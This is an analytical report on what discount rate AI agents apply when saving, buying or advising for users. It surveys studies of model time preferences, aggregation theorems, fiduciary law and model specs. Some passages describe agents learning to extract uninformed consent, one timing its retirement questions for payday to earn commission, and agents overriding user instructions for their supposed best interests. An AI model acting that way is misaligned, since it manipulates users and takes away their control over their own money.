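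| Model | Runs with a clear threshold | Of these, runs that fitted a discount factor |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 1,080 | 874 (81%) |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 1,044 | 626 (60%) |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 1,030 | 736 (71%) |
| Phi 4 | 1,029 | 700 (68%) |
| Phi 4 Reasoning | 758 | 324 (43%) |
| Phi 4 Reasoning Plus | 618 | 273 (44%) |
| OLMo 2 | 226 | 186 (82%) |
| Mistral v0.3 | 134 | Essentially none |

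In many of the runs that no discount rate fitted, the lowest wage the model would accept was below the unemployment benefit. Even a worker who cared only about today would reject such a wage. Larger models generally did better than small ones, but the versions of Phi 4 trained to reason step by step did worse than the ordinary version.

Cook and colleagues also presented the same mathematical problem as the sale of a financial asset, partly to keep the models from recognising a textbook exercise. The estimated discount factor was 0.46 higher with the job-search wording than with the asset-sale wording for Mistral Small 3.1, and 0.38 lower for Phi 4. The estimates would not differ this much between wordings if they reflected a stable time preference.

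The low estimates may not reflect impatience. The goal in the prompt was the highest lifetime income, and the only reason it included for discounting was the risk of death. A model that accepted a poor offer may have wrongly estimated the chance of a better one. Gabaix and Laibson make a similar point about people, whose poor foresight can look like discounting.

### The shape of the curve

*Utility Engineering* looked at how models' discount rates change with delay. The models chose between $1,000 now and sums from $500 to $30,000 after one to 60 months. For each delay, the researchers estimated the later sum that a model treated as equal to $1,000 now, then compared the results with exponential and hyperbolic curves. GPT-4o's choices followed a hyperbolic curve closely. As model size increased, the hyperbolic curve fitted better and the exponential curve fitted worse.

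The researchers take this to mean that larger models give considerable weight to the future, but the curve's shape alone doesn't show that, because a hyperbolic curve with a large k is very steep for the first few years. They also left out models whose answers gave no consistent curve, so the trend describes only the more consistent models.

One possible reason for the trend is that larger models answer more like people. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, put classic psychology questions to models from 2023 and 2024. On questions about preferences, which included risk and time, newer and larger models gave more human-like and less rational answers. Claude 3 Opus matched the typical human answer on four of six such questions, while the older Claude 2 matched it on one. On questions about beliefs, such as judging probabilities, the newer and larger models became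 more rational. Bini and colleagues suspect that training on human feedback explains some of the shift in preferences. If so, a developer who leaves the discount rate to the model may get a rough copy of the present bias of people in general, although copying is defensible only when the bias is the particular user's own.

### Changing a model's time preference

Some models change their time preferences when prompted to. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues, 2025) compared models' choices under future-oriented and present-oriented prompts. Two reasoning models, DeepSeek-Reasoner and grok-3-mini, chose later options under the future-oriented prompt, but adapted only partly to details about who was deciding and where that person lived. An agent built on one of them might respond well to "plan for the long term" and still not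 fully account for a user being 80 years old. Models that reasoned correctly about time also tended to be future-oriented when asked to decide as an AI.

Developers with access to a model's internal workings can change its choices without changing the prompt. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* reports a pattern of activity in Qwen3-4B that differed between short-term and long-term answers. Adding this pattern to the model's activity multiplied the odds of a long-term answer over a short-term one by about 3.4, and subtracting it made short-term answers more likely. Stronger adjustments made the writing worse. The method can make a model more or less patient, but nobody has shown that it can set a specific discount rate, such as 4%.

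Changing one of a model's preferences may change another. Leng and Nguyen, in *Latent Neural Coupling of Risk and Time Preferences in LLMs*, found a similar internal pattern for risk. Pushing models towards caution raised their implied discount rates, and pushing them towards risk-taking lowered those rates. In contrast, more cautious people tend to be more patient. A developer who makes a shopping agent more careful with money could therefore unintentionally make it more short-sighted.

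Retraining is another option. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) trained a model to show a chosen attitude to risk, but it is an open question whether the same training would work for time preferences. They also found that risk preferences across twelve models shifted with the wording of the experiment.

### Why the measurements disagree

Early studies concluded that models were less patient than people. In *Can LLMs Capture Human Preferences?* (2023), GPT-4's choices implied yearly discount rates of roughly 120% to 147% when it reasoned before answering, so a dollar due in a year was worth 40 to 45 cents today. *LLM economicus?* (2024), which offered models $1,000 after delays of one month to 50 years, also found that they discounted more steeply than people.

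The human figures explain part of the contradiction with later work. People in the 27-question comparison valued a dollar received in a year at only 17 cents today. The 2023 GPT-4, which had been described as impatient, would have looked patient beside them. Thaler found that people discount small sums much more steeply than large ones, so comparing a model's patience with people's means little unless both answered the same questions.

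The tasks also measure different things. A choice between two sums shows how a model discounts money. The lifetime simulation estimates how a saver would have to discount welfare to end up with the same wealth as someone who follows the model's advice. Advice may also draw on different training material than choices do, since books and websites about personal finance mostly tell readers to save more. A model has no use for money, so when a researcher asks which sum it would take, it has to answer as an imagined person. Qwen3-4B seems to have answered as someone short of cash, and Qwen3-8B as a recovering addict practising self-control.

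Model size and reasoning both affect time preferences, though not always in the same direction. Writing out its reasoning made Qwen3-4B stick with immediate money, but made Qwen3-8B more likely to change its answer as the later sum grew. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) found in *Sparks of Rationality* that reasoning generally made models' choices more consistent, but that models still took only limited account of money losing value.

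The most consistent result comes from the advice study, where three models from two companies all gave advice that implied a negative ρ. The discount factors for GPT-5.2 and the newer GPT-5.6 Terra differed by only 0.002. This is some reason to expect general-purpose chatbots to keep recommending heavy saving to people who ask in ordinary language, but it gives little indication of what the same models would do when buying a heating system.

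### From answers to real money

None of these experiments let a model spend a user's money. Choukhmane and colleagues measured what would happen to people who followed the advice exactly, which they stress is different from the effect of receiving it. They mention early evidence that customers of an AI investment adviser do act on its recommendations. When an agent has permission to move money, the gap between advice and action mostly disappears, and the user may not notice how patient the agent is until their current account is empty.

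An agent would usually know more about its principal's finances than a chatbot given a 40-word description. Access to bank records might not make it much less patient, though, since GPT-5.2's advice changed little when the researchers added the missing facts. The agent's instructions, most of which its developer writes, could matter more.

The experiments also provide little evidence about whether an agent would stick to a plan. The simulated savers got their advice from a model with no memory, and the questionnaire studies didn't retest models when the later date arrived. An agent that discounts hyperbolically could schedule a user's retirement payment a week ahead and then cancel it on payday, as a user with present bias does. A test over many turns could detect such reversals. *Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs* (2026) sets up a test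 of this kind, which measures how many simulated minutes a model keeps waiting for a delayed reward.

A developer can get a more relevant figure by testing the finished agent on the purchases and transfers it will make. For the heating system, the developer would vary the yearly savings until the agent switches its choice, then repeat the test with the two systems in the opposite order, with different wording, and with the whole decision moved a year into the future. If the agent switches at $500 a year in one version and $900 in another, its implied discount rates are about 2.9% and 10.3%, and it has no settled rate for the user to approve or reject.

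## What the choice of rate does when millions delegate

An agent that applies the wrong discount rate for one user leads one household to save too much or buy the wrong heating system. If a developer builds that rate into a model that millions of agents run on, millions of households make the same mistake.

### How many people ask AI about money

In a Gallup survey from spring 2026, three-quarters of Americans said they had sought financial guidance in the past year. *Where Americans and Canadians Turn for Financial Guidance* (Kemp) reports that one in five of those had turned to AI, or about 15% of all adults. *Some US adults are using AI for financial guidance* (Morga, 2026) reports that about a quarter of the Gen Z and millennial adults who sought guidance used AI, compared with 7% of the baby boomers who did. Surveys with a different question find many more users. In one by the bank TD,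 covered in American Banker's *More Americans asking AI for financial advice*, 77% of Gen Z and 30% of boomers said they use AI to make financial decisions.

Far fewer people let AI act alone than consult it. Nearly half of online shoppers consult AI before buying, according to PYMNTS's *48% of Online Shoppers Now Use AI Before Buying* (2026), but its later report, *AI Takes the First Step in Shopping* (2026), found that shoppers make the final purchase themselves. One in ten consumers trusts an agent to complete a transaction without approval, according to an Accenture survey described by Hale (2026) in *Report claims most of us now trust a personal AI agent*. A default discount rate therefore reaches most people as advice, which they may still follow. JD Power's *Financially Stressed Canadians Expect Banks to Provide Guidance* (2026) reports that 41% of Canadians who use AI use it for financial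 advice, and that 73% of those act on the advice.

### Errors that no longer cancel

People who decide for themselves apply very different rates. In *Does cross-modal discounting generalize to non-WEIRD cultures?* (2025), the hyperbolic discount rate k averaged 0.038 among American participants and 0.009 among Japanese ones, and 42% of the Americans and 69% of the Japanese chose later income over earlier income. A single default would remove these differences, along with the even larger ones between people in the same country.

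A shared default rate would also change how mistakes add up. Suppose that random errors put each user's spending for the year about $3,200 too high or too low. Across a million users, these errors would nearly cancel, leaving an average error of around $3 per user. But if the default rate leads every user to save $1,000 too much, the average error is $1,000 however many users there are.

When people choose for themselves, their errors don't fully cancel out. If most people are present-biased, they already err in the same direction, and a common default rate could improve on their choices. The default does harm if its error is larger than the one it replaces.

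A developer can also change everyone's rate at once by releasing a new model or rewriting its instructions. Mazyaki and colleagues used a prompt to make models more future-oriented, and those models adapted only partly to the person they were deciding for. One added sentence could therefore shift the rates applied for very different users together.

### Saving, borrowing and interest rates

Choukhmane and colleagues simulated people one at a time, with market returns that didn't depend on how much people saved in total, so the economy-wide figures below are illustrations, not estimates.

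If ten million users behaved like the one who plans to save $300 every payday and then cancels, agents that followed the payday instruction to cancel would save nothing for them. Agents that corrected for present bias would save $36 billion a year and collect another $9 billion from employers. Agents that applied Stern's values of ρ and η to each user's own budget would probably save much more.

Borrowing would fall too. Suppose each of these users also owed $2,000 on a credit card at 22%. Lenders would lose $4.4 billion a year in interest if agents paid off the debt, but would keep collecting it if agents copied their users' impatience.

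Extra saving on a large scale lowers the return on capital. In the economy considered earlier, capital receives 30% of income and wears out at 5% a year, and technology raises consumption by 1.3% a year. If households have a ρ of 2.7% and an η of 1, the Ramsey formula gives a long-run return of 4%, and they save 21% of output. If they all delegate to agents with a ρ of 0.1%, the return eventually falls to 1.4% and saving rises to about 30%. Output ends up about 16% higher than it would have been and consumption about 3% higher. But households that moved to the new saving rate immediately would first have to cut consumption by about 11%.

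Chatbots' unusually patient advice might lower returns much less than its negative ρ suggests, because the same estimates imply an η of 5.3. With consumption growing by 1.3% a year, the return would be about 3.6% (−3.3% + 5.3 × 1.3%), not far below the original 4%. This calculation leaves out saving against risk, which a saver with such a high η would do a lot of.

Copying each user's rate would leave average saving roughly where it is but could widen the gaps between people. Suppose two users earn 4% on savings and have an η of 1, but one has a ρ of 1% and the other a ρ of 7%. If their agents carry out these preferences exactly, the patient user's spending grows by about 3% a year and the impatient user's shrinks by about 3%. If they start out spending the same amount, the patient user spends about 5.6 times as much after 30 years. Ramsey expected in 1928 that such differences would eventually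 divide society into a thrifty class living in comfort and a spendthrift class living at subsistence level. Agents could speed this up, because they don't put off applying for a loan or forget to move money.

### A million heating systems

A shared rate also makes demand for durable goods respond more abruptly to price changes. Suppose a million users need new heating, and their agents value a better system only for its savings of $500 a year for 20 years. If the users' rates are spread evenly between 0% and 10%, a manufacturer that cuts the better system's extra price from $6,800 to $6,790 gains about 1,700 buyers. If every agent uses 4%, the same cut raises sales from zero to a million, because at that rate the savings are worth $6,795 today.

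Manufacturers would soon find this threshold and price just below it. If the developer then lowered the default to 3%, every agent would value the savings at $7,439, and manufacturers with little competition could raise the price by about $640. Much of the benefit of the lower rate could go to these manufacturers instead of the users.

At the original extra price of $7,500, agents acting for present-biased users with a yearly discount rate of 4% buy none of the better systems, whether they copy the bias or correct it, because even the corrected value of the savings is less than the extra price.

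The million ordinary systems would do $20 billion of damage in 100 years. If the agents count the damage and discount everything at one rate, the better system is worthwhile at any rate below about 3.7%. Raising that rate from 3.6% to 3.8% would therefore change the decision for all million users. If users' rates were instead spread evenly between 0% and 10%, raising each by 0.2 percentage points would change the decision for only about 20,000 of them.

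Decisions about saving and about durable goods also affect each other. If delegated saving pushed the return on capital from 4% down to 3.5%, agents that discount at the market return and count the damage would start ordering the better system, even without instructions to give the future more weight.

### The average user has no single rate

A developer looking for a neutral default might average either its users' rates or their discount factors. With equal numbers of users at 1% and 7%, averaging the rates gives 4%. Averaging the discount factors gives a rate that falls as the delay grows, as also happens when the right rate is uncertain.

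| Delay | Factor at 1% | Factor at 7% | Average factor | Equivalent rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.990 | 0.935 | 0.962 | 3.9% |
| 20 years | 0.820 | 0.258 | 0.539 | 3.1% |
| 50 years | 0.608 | 0.034 | 0.321 | 2.3% |
| 100 years | 0.370 | 0.001 | 0.185 | 1.7% |

At the average rate of 4%, the heating system's $20,000 of damage is worth $396 today. The two kinds of user would value it at about $3,700 on average, so a default set at the average rate would give the damage about a ninth of the weight that users do.

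The group is also time-inconsistent, although each member is consistent. If the group can have $100 in 20 years or $103 in 21, its members value the $100 at $53.90 today and the $103 at $54.23, on average, so the group plans to wait. After 20 years, the $103 is a year away and worth $99.12 on average, so the group takes the $100. No member has changed preference, since the 1% users favor the $103 throughout and the 7% users favor the $100. But the 7% users place little value on either sum when it is 20 years away, so the 1% users' preference determines the group's choice. When the money is close, the 7% users' preference for the $100 is strong enough to reverse it.

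Jackson and Yariv (2011), in *Collective Dynamic Choice*, prove that this problem is general. They consider people who must share a single stream of consumption and whose constant discount rates are not all the same. The group's ranking of possible streams should be time-consistent, and it should place one stream above another whenever every member does. The only smooth ranking that meets both conditions follows one member's preferences alone. Voting doesn't help, because unless the options are very limited, the group can end up preferring A to B, B to C and C to A.

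Jackson and Yariv had laboratory subjects choose on behalf of people with different discount factors. Three-quarters of the subjects showed present bias, and fewer than 2% were time-consistent.

The theorem matters when people share an outcome, as with a couple's joint savings, a pension fund or the heating in a block of flats. A developer can still serve a million users with separate bank accounts, since each agent can apply its own user's rate.

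Pooled data can mislead a developer even when users share nothing. Suppose 30% of users care only about today and the other 70% discount at a steady 4%. The average discount factor for every later date is then 0.7/1.04^t, which is the quasi-hyperbolic formula with a β of 0.7. A developer who fitted one curve to everyone's choices would find present bias in a population where no one's preferences reverse. Agents that set β to 1 to correct this apparent bias would impose a 4% rate on the 30% who care only about today.

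Millner and Heal (2018), in *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice*, reply that a group can be consistent without a dictator, provided each member's weight shrinks over time by that member's own discount factor. In the example, the 7% users' share of the weight falls from 50% to 24% over 20 years. The group then values the $103 at about $100.60 and waits, as planned. Jackson and Yariv rule this out by assuming that the group ranks future streams the same way whatever the date.

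Millner and Heal defend the shifting weights with a story about twins who inherit equal shares of a fortune at 60. Ada spends hers quickly and Bertha saves. A planner who returned after ten years and gave the twins equal weight again would take some of Bertha's savings and give them to Ada. They think most people would find that unfair. They also point out that the laboratory subjects never faced the same choice again later, so the experiments didn't test whether anyone would abandon a plan.

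### Pitis's result for artificial agents

Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, reaches a similar conclusion about reinforcement learning. Developers usually give a learning agent Markovian rewards, which depend only on the current situation and the action the agent takes in it. Pitis asks whether such rewards can represent the combined wishes of several principals, such as a couple, Alice and Bob, who share a household robot. He assumes four axioms:

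1. Alice, Bob and the robot each rank uncertain prospects in the way standard expected-utility theory requires.
2. What each of them prefers today for tomorrow is what they will prefer tomorrow.
3. If Alice and Bob are both indifferent between two prospects, so is the robot.
4. The method works for any preferences Alice and Bob might have, and both of them count.

The first two axioms imply that the value of any plan is the reward now plus a discount factor times the value of the rest of the plan. By a theorem of the economist John Harsanyi, the first and third axioms imply that the robot's values must be a weighted sum of Alice's and Bob's, with the same weights in every situation.

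These two results conflict. Take two plans that begin with the same action and differ from tomorrow on, and suppose Alice is indifferent between them but Bob isn't. If the difference will be worth 1 to Bob tomorrow, it is worth γ_B to him today, where γ_B is his discount factor. Alice adds nothing to the weighted sum, so the difference is worth w_B to the robot tomorrow and w_B × γ_B today, where w_B is Bob's weight. But with its own discount factor γ, the robot must value the difference today at γ × w_B, so γ must equal γ_B. The same argument, applied to two plans between which only Bob is indifferent, shows that γ must also equal Alice's discount factor. Both conditions can hold only if Alice and Bob discount equally, and the fourth axiom rules out assuming that they do.

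Pitis describes an agent with two objectives, work and play, that are discounted at different rates. A day of play is worth 0.5, with a daily discount factor of 0.5, and a day of work is worth 0.3, with a factor of 0.9. The total value is 1.00 for playing forever, 3.00 for working forever, and 3.20 for playing today and working from tomorrow. The agent therefore plays today and plans to work tomorrow. But the next day it faces the same choice, so it plays again, and it ends up playing forever, the worst of the three outcomes.

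In his remedy, the agent stores one extra number for each objective instead of its whole history. Each number starts at 1, and at every step the agent multiplies it by that objective's discount factor divided by the agent's own. If the agent's factor is 0.9, the number for work stays at 1 and the number for play falls to about 0.56 after a day. On the second day, one more day of play followed by work is worth 0.56 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 3.00, or about 2.98. Starting work that day is worth 3.00, so the agent starts. Millner and Heal describe the same shift in weights.

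The axioms don't determine the agent's own discount factor, and Pitis calls the choice a normative question that his paper leaves open. He also notes that the conflict would disappear if one time preference were objectively correct for everyone. A uniform social rate also removes the conflict, but it does so by disregarding how Alice and Bob discount.

### Serving successive generations

Shifting weights are harder to defend when the principals change. An agent might run a family trust or a public fund for a century. Under Pitis's remedy, it would keep following a plan based on its first principals' preferences. If those principals were the 1% and 7% users, the 7% users' share of the weight would fall to about 0.3% after 100 years. People born during that century would have no say in the plan. Pitis accepts this as a strong argument against using dynamic consistency to settle policy over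 long periods.

One solution is to reset the weights after a set number of steps, so that each generation gets a turn at planning. Pitis prefers historical discounting, in which the agent blends the inherited weights with those of its current principals at every step. He tests it on a version of the work and play example in which tastes shift over the first ten days towards playing only occasionally. An agent that keeps none of the inherited weights plays for five days and then every tenth day, which is worth 2.635 by the first day's preferences. An agent that keeps 90% of them at each step plays once, works for 14 days, and then plays every tenth day. That is worth 3.105, or 97% of the 3.200 from the first day's best plan. The agent departs somewhat from its original plan, but the first planner loses very little and the agent still ends up following later preferences.

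Millner and Heal also treat successive generations differently from twins. In their example, a nation decides each year how much oil to extract, based on how much the citizens then alive care about the future. Millner and Heal expect each generation to decide afresh because past and future citizens have no vote, but they don't claim that this is right.

A developer could instead fix the discount rates and let each generation decide what it values. *Separating Discounting from Changing Utility* (Webb, 2026) shows that later decision-makers can then change their minds about what counts as an improvement, but the rates already settle many choices about when to have it. At a constant 4%, for example, one better year now is worth more than two better years starting in 20 years but less than three, whether "better" means cleaner air or warmer homes.

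### How agents affect their users' patience

Users' own preferences have been held fixed so far, but using an agent may change them. Li, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Time is shrinking in the eye of AI*, found that people made more impatient choices when they believed an agent was AI rather than human. The researchers suggest that people associate AI with speed, which makes delays feel longer.

In the first experiment in *Artificial intelligence makes consumers more impatient* (Petrova, 2026), participants imagined booking a holiday, asked either a chatbot or a human specialist for advice, and waited 20 seconds for the reply. They then chose between a $30 rebate immediately and a $35 rebate in four weeks. Those who had asked the chatbot took the $30 more often and said that four weeks felt further away. In later experiments, the effect disappeared when the reply was instant, when participants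 heard that the chatbot took extra time to do a careful job, or when the offer gave a calendar date instead of a delay.

The same distortion made long car loans feel even longer, which led people to choose shorter terms with higher monthly payments. That would save them interest, so the distortion doesn't always lead to poor financial decisions. In 2022, borrowers on LendingTree, a website that uses an algorithm to select loans, also took shorter loans than the industry average, though they may have differed from other borrowers in other ways.

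These effects appear in single decisions, most of them hypothetical, and don't show that using AI makes people less patient in the rest of their lives. But if an agent infers a discount rate from choices its user made while waiting for its replies, it may record impatience that it helped to cause, and then apply that rate to decisions about the heating system. Developers could probably avoid much of this error by showing dates.

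Other systems are meant to change people's patience. The simulated reminders that Moore and colleagues studied made a person more far-sighted for one step at a time. The researchers considered a missed reminder worse than an unnecessary one, so they looked for a user model that would trigger every needed reminder, even if it also triggered some unnecessary ones. For one person doing physical therapy, an unnecessary reminder is somewhat annoying. If millions of agents made the same trade-off with saving, they would also push people who already save enough. No real people took part, so it is unknown whether such reminders would have a lasting effect.

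### Prices, overrides and regulation

The economy-wide effects will probably be smaller than these illustrations suggest. When delegated saving lowers interest rates, companies and other households borrow more, and agents that discount at the market return have less reason to save. Agents that use a fixed social rate don't respond this way, so the dampening weakens as more developers choose such a rate.

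Users can also refuse. Morga reports that only 3% of Americans trust AI "a great deal" with money, and in the TD survey only 18% would trust it to make financial recommendations autonomously. Suppose 15% of American adults ask AI about money and, like the Canadians, 73% of those who ask act on the answer. If everyone who acted saved an extra $100 a month, the average across all adults would be about $11 a month.

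Overrides work best when users notice what the agent is doing. Someone whose current account is empty will complain, but a user whose agent ordered the ordinary heating system may never learn that a better one existed. Competition between developers would help if their models erred in different directions, but all three models tested gave unusually patient financial advice.

Regulation can make the discount rate irrelevant to some decisions. Many countries cap tax-free pension contributions and set minimum efficiency standards for appliances. If the law banned the ordinary heating system, agents would order the better one whatever discount rate they used.

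Price changes also affect people who never delegated anything. A retiree who lives on the interest from $500,000 gets $20,000 a year at 4% and $15,000 at 3%. Price changes do little to prevent the damage in 100 years, because the people it would harm aren't yet alive to pay to avoid it.

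## Who should set the rate: the user, the developer or the law

Whoever sets a default discount rate decides for everyone whose agent uses it, and for people not yet born, who can't object. The person choosing may pick a good rate and still have no right to impose it. A doctor may know better than a patient how much the patient should drink, but that doesn't entitle the doctor to lock up the patient's alcohol. Likewise, two people could agree that a user would do best to discount at 4% but disagree about whether the agent should apply that rate or whatever rate the user asks for.

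Part of the rate is factual, so nobody needs special authority to set that part. If the user's account pays 4% after inflation, the agent can look that up. The dispute is about the value judgements, such as how much weight to give the user's comfort this year relative to their comfort in 20 years, and how much to give other people's losses.

### Asking the user

Few people have ever used a discount rate, so an agent that asks the user for one may get an unreliable answer. A user might say 7% because their shares have returned that much, without knowing whether the figure allows for inflation. The better heating system's savings justify its extra cost only at rates below about 2.9%, so a mistake as small as saying 4% instead of 2% would leave the user with the ordinary system.

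Asking a user for a discount rate can also create the preference it is meant to measure. Kanwal and Tran cite research showing that people express different preferences depending on whether they choose between options, rate them or price them. People also tend to value an option more after choosing it, especially if their preference was weak or uncertain beforehand. A user who enters 7% on a setup screen may therefore defend that rate later, even if they had no firm view when they entered it.

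Questions about goals and deadlines are easier to answer. If the user plans to sell the house in ten years, the better system will save them only $5,000 before they leave, which is less than the extra $7,500 at any positive discount rate. The agent then doesn't need to know how patient the user is, unless buyers will pay more for a house with better heating. Goals are less decisive than deadlines because people can state them without knowing what they cost. A user who wants another $500,000 in 20 years would have to save about $16,800 a year at 4%, and might choose a smaller goal after seeing that figure.

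The agent could instead calculate the result at two rates and let the user compare the results. The user then judges consequences instead of percentages, but the agent can influence the answer by its choice of rates, even when its calculations are accurate. At 1% and 3%, the heating savings are worth $9,023 and $7,439, so the decision looks close. At 4% and 7%, they are worth $6,795 and $5,297, and the better system looks like a mistake. The agent can reduce this influence by also giving the rate at which its recommendation would change and, for comparison, a rate the user knows, such as the interest on their savings.

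For most users, the agent should probably consider deadlines first, because they may settle the decision, and compare two rates only if the decision still depends on the rate. Asking for a discount rate makes more sense when the principal is a company whose finance department already uses one.

In the heating case, the agent might say: "I recommend the ordinary system. The better one costs $7,500 more and would save you about $500 a year for 20 years. I've assumed that you'll stay in the house and that your savings will keep earning 4% after inflation. On those assumptions, the better system would leave you about $700 worse off in today's money. I haven't counted the damage to other people, which I estimate at $20,000 in 100 years."

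Suppose the user replies, "My bank is about to cut the rate to 2%." The agent could answer: "Then I recommend the better system, which would leave you about $680 better off. The two systems would leave you equally well off at a rate of about 2.9%. Counting the damage would strengthen the case for the better system, so you don't need to decide about that now."

The user has corrected the agent without needing to know what a discount rate is. But an agent that makes 40 purchases a week can't have this conversation about each one, and many users would approve anything to make the questions stop. In *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence*, Benthall and Shekman (2023) point out that most people don't read the contracts they sign online. They also warn that a system trained to maximise advertising clicks, for example, can learn to present choices in a way that gets uninformed consent, even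 if nobody designed it to. An agent that earned its developer a commission on spending could similarly learn to ask about retirement payments on payday.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI have published

Users can't answer every question, so developers have to decide what an agent does when a user hasn't answered. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave. It says Claude should consider the goals behind a request as well as the user's immediate desires, and should give weight to the "long-term flourishing of the user and not just their immediate interests", without being paternalistic.

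They also want Claude to respect users' right to make decisions about "things within their own life and purview". If a user wants a software bug fixed in a way Claude disagrees with, Claude can voice its concerns but should try to fix it the user's way. By the same reasoning, if a user asks Claude to cancel a retirement payment on payday, Claude should mention the $75 the employer would add, then cancel it.

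OpenAI reorganised its equivalent document, the Model Spec, around five values in October 2026. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists them as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI calls faithfulness the foundation and says its models don't yet fully behave as the Spec describes.

*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a new passage that bears on correcting a user's short-sightedness. OpenAI wants its models to consider how a user might respond to more information or a chance to think, as when someone might regret sending an angry email. A model can raise such considerations, but it should not act on a forecast of the user's eventual choice as if it were "a decision the user has already made". An agent following this passage could warn the user on payday, but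 it could not keep the $300 in the retirement account just because it expected the user to be grateful later.

Both companies therefore favour advice over correction. Neither company sets a discount rate in these passages or explains how much harm to people not yet born should count. Askell and colleagues distinguish Claude's principals from others whose interests it should weigh, such as third parties in a conversation. They also want Claude to care about humanity as a whole, which could include future people but doesn't determine how much weight they get.

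In the passage that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI warns against a model privately deciding "what future society should choose". That warning is a reason for an agent not to adopt Stern's discount rate on its own initiative. But ignoring the damage from the heating system is also a decision that affects future people, and the user is less likely to notice it.

OpenAI also wants its models to control and communicate the side effects of their actions. Mowshowitz reports that this is now a user-level principle, which users can explicitly override. He regrets the change, although one of Anthropic's Opus models told him it made no practical difference. If the damage counts as a side effect, a heating agent that followed the Spec would mention it unless the user told it not to.

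Neither company tries to write a rule for every decision. Askell and colleagues generally prefer good judgement to strict rules, and OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that the company's models need judgement where instructions don't address a situation. But Askell and colleagues accept that rules make more sense when errors would have severe consequences, when individual judgement may be unreliable, or when a lack of firm commitments would encourage manipulation. Models' judgement about time does look unreliable, since some models' implied discount rates changed with the wording of a question or the order of the options.

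A developer could have the agent choose the rate by a rule that users can check, such as discounting money at the interest rate the user pays or earns.

### Developers' interests

Developers know more than most users about what their agents do and can test them before release, but they also have their own interests. Askell and colleagues describe Claude as central to Anthropic's commercial success. OpenAI (2025) listed protecting the company from legal and reputational harm among the goals of its Model Spec, in a version since replaced. Neither motive obviously favours a high or a low discount rate, but the businesses that build products on these models may have a clearer preference, because lenders earn more from impatient customers and fund managers earn more from patient ones.

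Anthropic wants Claude to respect the right of operators, the businesses that build products on its models, to "make reasonable product decisions without requiring justification". A default discount rate could count as a product decision. A user whose bank offers an agent might then not know whether the bank or the model's developer chose the rate, or whether anyone did.

OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* gives developers a reason to hold back. The company doesn't want its models to decide which instructions to obey based on OpenAI's view of what is good for society, because it would then be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". Choosing a value of ρ for everyone's descendants would fit that description. But a developer who says nothing still has influence, because a model's choices imply a discount rate. The developer can tell users what the agent assumes and make the assumption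 easy to change.

### Obedience and best interests

A fiduciary, such as a trustee, lawyer, doctor or company director, is an agent with a legal duty to act with loyalty and care towards a principal. The law imposes this duty because principals are vulnerable to agents with more expertise or power, and because no contract can specify in advance everything the agent should do.

Legal scholars read the duty of loyalty either as a duty to obey the principal's directions or as a duty to serve the principal's best interests, which gives the fiduciary more discretion. An obedient agent would cancel the retirement payment on payday. An agent serving the user's best interests might delay the cancellation, much as an email provider may briefly keep deleted messages in case the user deleted them by mistake. Benthall and Shekman, who use the email example, favour the best-interests reading for AI because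 instructions to a complex system are always incomplete and the system's design can manipulate those instructions.

The table lists six steps for designing or auditing an AI system that acts for a fiduciary. The right-hand column applies them to the heating case.

| Step | What the designer asks | In the heating case |
|---|---|---|
| Context | What is the setting, and what rules apply? | Household purchases with the user's savings |
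| Identification | Who are the principals? | The user, but not the people harmed in 100 years |
| Assessment | What are their best interests? Are future rewards discounted, and by how much? | $500 a year, discounted at the 4% the account pays |
| Aggregation | How should the system combine several principals' interests? | Relevant only if, say, a couple owns the house |
| Loyalty | Does the system serve those interests? | No hidden commission from a heating company |
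| Care | Is the system prudent enough for the setting? | A sound forecast of energy prices |

The discount rate comes up in the third step, so a designer must first settle who the principals are. This limits how much fiduciary law can protect strangers. A loyal agent has no special duty to the people who would suffer the $20,000 of damage, and its duty to the user may be a reason to ignore them. Benthall and Shekman note that fiduciaries must still obey other laws, so strangers would have to rely on those laws for protection.

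The best-interests reading may require an agent to correct its user's time preferences. Benthall and Shekman describe an argument by Puaschunder that a data fiduciary, a company with duties of loyalty to the people whose data it holds, may have to correct its principals' inconsistencies and be more rational, or even more patient, than they are. Correcting an inconsistency can still leave the user's own long-run patience in place, but being more patient than the user replaces it with someone else's and so needs a stronger justification.

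Benthall and Shekman suggest that an AI system could assume one level of patience when inferring what a principal values, and a greater level when making recommendations. Skalse and Abate's theorem implies that such a system may mistake what the principal values. The suggestion is easier to defend for a system that gives advice the principal can ignore than for one that moves the money itself.

A court could also reject a user's past behaviour as evidence of their interests. Benthall and Shekman imagine a social media company that defends an addictive service by arguing that heavy use shows what its users want. They think a court might call this negligent, given the research on addiction and well-being. A shopping company that defended a 40% discount rate by citing its customers' late-night purchases could face the same objection.

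### How general legal standards work

Courts usually judge a fiduciary's conduct after the event, and how fiduciary duties apply to AI is unsettled. The European Union's Data Governance Act already requires companies that help people manage their data rights to act in those people's best interests, but a shopping agent is a different kind of service. Benthall and Shekman say that following the steps they propose may be necessary for compliance but would never guarantee it. A future law could give developers more certainty through a safe harbour, a standard that developers can meet to be treated as compliant. The standard might require agents to use the interest rate their principal faces, disclose that rate and record any departure from it.

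A general standard can take a long time to catch up with new knowledge. An American court laid down the prudent man rule for trustees in 1830. American law did not replace it with the prudent investor rule until the 1990s, some 40 years after economists had developed the portfolio theory behind the new rule. Under the newer rule, trustees weigh risk against return across a whole portfolio, and they need not sell shares in certain companies just because a beneficiary objects to them politically. A standard discount rate could similarly override the preference of a seriously ill user who has good reason to spend now.

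In Jacobin's *How Much Liberty Should We Limit?* (2026), Sarah Conly argues that society is justified in restricting people's liberty to protect them from their own destructive choices more often than we usually think. Her view could justify a law that stops an agent from taking out a ruinous loan for its user. It less easily justifies a legal discount rate for every purchase, since most impatient purchases aren't destructive.

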